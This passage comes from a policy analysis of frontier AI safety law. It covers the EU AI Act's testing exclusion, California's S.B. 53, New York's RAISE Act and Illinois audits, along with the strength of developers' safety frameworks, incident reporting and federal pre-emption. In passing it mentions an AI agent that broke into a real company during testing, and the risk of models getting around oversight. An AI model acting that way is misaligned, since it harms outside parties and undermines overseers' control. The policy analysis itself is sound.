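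The argument for applying the Act depends partly on when a model enters service. Apollo Research argues that a company may put a system into service by releasing it to its own staff, and that the Act may also apply when people in the EU use the system's output. On this reading, the exclusion covers only activity before the internal release. The Act could then cover a model that OpenAI's engineers were already using for their work, but perhaps not one that existed only in experiments.

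Article 2(8) also says that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a real company has acted in the real world, but OpenAI never meant to test it there, and a court could read the phrase as covering only tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory.

The Commission may be able to avoid much of this dispute by asking whether both companies' security and risk management are adequate for the other models they sell in Europe. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluation as integral to a model's whole life cycle, which supports examining tests done before release. But neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines can extend the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

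If the companies win, the EU will have tougher penalties than California, but its rules won't cover some of the most dangerous work, because developers often test a model with its safeguards off long before they sell it. California's S.B. 53 partly avoids this gap by requiring the safety framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight.

### Weak plans and smaller promises

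A law that requires companies to follow their own safety plans can make a bad plan compulsory without improving it. When Governor Newsom signed California's S.B. 53 in September 2025, the median developer's safety framework scored 18% on criteria that Stelling and colleagues had drawn from other industries. The law requires frameworks to cover ten subjects, which might force a company to fill some gaps. But a vague paragraph on each subject could be enough to comply, and vague promises like xAI's are hard to enforce.

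Enforcement also depends on finding out what the company did. Akerman, a law firm, says that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their frameworks. Illinois tried to create one by requiring annual independent audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York legislators originally passed a similar requirement, but that it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. The Illinois auditors will judge each company against its own standards, so a company with a weak plan can still pass.

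Binding plans could also become weaker over time. A company's lawyers have a reason to delete any promise that might lead to a penalty, particularly if a rival has promised less. Anthropic's decision to keep two documents is the most suggestive evidence of this, because it left its broader views on best practice in the voluntary one, where falling short is not in itself a violation. But Anthropic had written the voluntary policy years before S.B. 53, and a company might well want separate documents for its ambitions and its legal duties anyway.

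Other apparent examples are less convincing. Less than two months after S.B. 53 took effect, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, but it did so in its voluntary policy and gave other reasons. xAI dropped its capability thresholds in August 2025, before Newsom signed the law. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to score the same companies' frameworks before and after the law applied, and compare them with the frameworks of developers it didn't cover.

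Larger penalties should give developers more reason to promise less. California's penalty of $1 million per violation gives a large developer little financial reason to weaken its plan, although it may still fear the publicity of a lawsuit. The EU's fines give it a much stronger reason, but a signatory can't remove the parts of its plan that the Code requires. If California raised its penalties without adding minimum standards, developers would probably write shorter and vaguer frameworks.

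METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how minimum standards might improve developers' safety plans. It is a model plan for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on S.B. 53. An inexperienced company could adapt it, and regulators could ask a company why its plan left out something the example included.

### Information for stricter rules

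Defenders of these laws can accept most of this criticism and still support them. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators who know which safeguards failed, and how often, should be able to write better rules later.

The investigations of 2026 lend some support to this argument. If California's complaint is accurate, OpenAI had voluntarily made public only about a third of the incidents it described to investigators. The EU's AI Office also needed its legal powers to ask for more than OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered. In both cases, though, officials obtained the information by investigating after a well-known accident rather than through routine reports.

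Routine reports may be less useful. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the incidents its officials have reviewed, but without naming the companies. New York's first report is due in 2028 and must include any changes to the law that the office recommends. Researchers can't use anonymous totals to compare AI developers the way King and Lenox compared chemical companies.

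Officials in different states could at least learn from the confidential reports that each state receives. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already share. The RAISE Act lets New York's office pass incident reports to other government bodies. If a second state saw the same failure at another company, it could then warn developers before the failure caused serious harm.

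Whether these laws are enough depends on how quickly legislators act on what they learn. Collecting reports for a year to write a better law is reasonable if the incidents in the meantime resemble the theft of a few datasets. But if one of them could kill thousands of people, there is a case for letting officials block a release without first waiting for the data.

### Company positions on state and federal law

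OpenAI and Anthropic both accept state laws of this kind. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to support federal pre-emption, under which federal law would displace state AI rules. It has since endorsed the nearly identical laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", since the states would set the pattern and the federal government could follow. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules.

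Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53 but said it would prefer a federal standard, for consistency across the country. In June 2025, Dario Amodei had argued against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation because it would have stopped states from acting without creating a national policy. Anthropic's 2026 federal proposal would also leave developers open to liability under state law. Both companies stayed out of the technology industry's fierce lobbying against the Illinois bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

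Both companies' support for the laws is compatible with self-interest. They already published safety frameworks, so the laws add relatively little burden for them and require similar work from competitors that had done less. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the rules are strict enough, though that isn't a reason to oppose the laws.

The effect of federal pre-emption on safety depends on whether Congress sets a minimum or a maximum standard. A minimum would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline and Illinois its audits, while a maximum modelled on S.B. 53 would abolish both. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS notes, even as bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have adopted the same approach based on safety frameworks.

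California and New York already allow for a national standard on incident reporting. Each state can designate a federal rule as equivalent to its own if the federal rule is at least about as strict, and developers can then comply by following the federal rule. In New York, they must also send the state a copy of each report.

The patchwork of state laws is not yet much of a burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's. Pre-emption would be easier to justify if states imposed conflicting duties, for example if one required a company to publish test results that another required it to keep secret.
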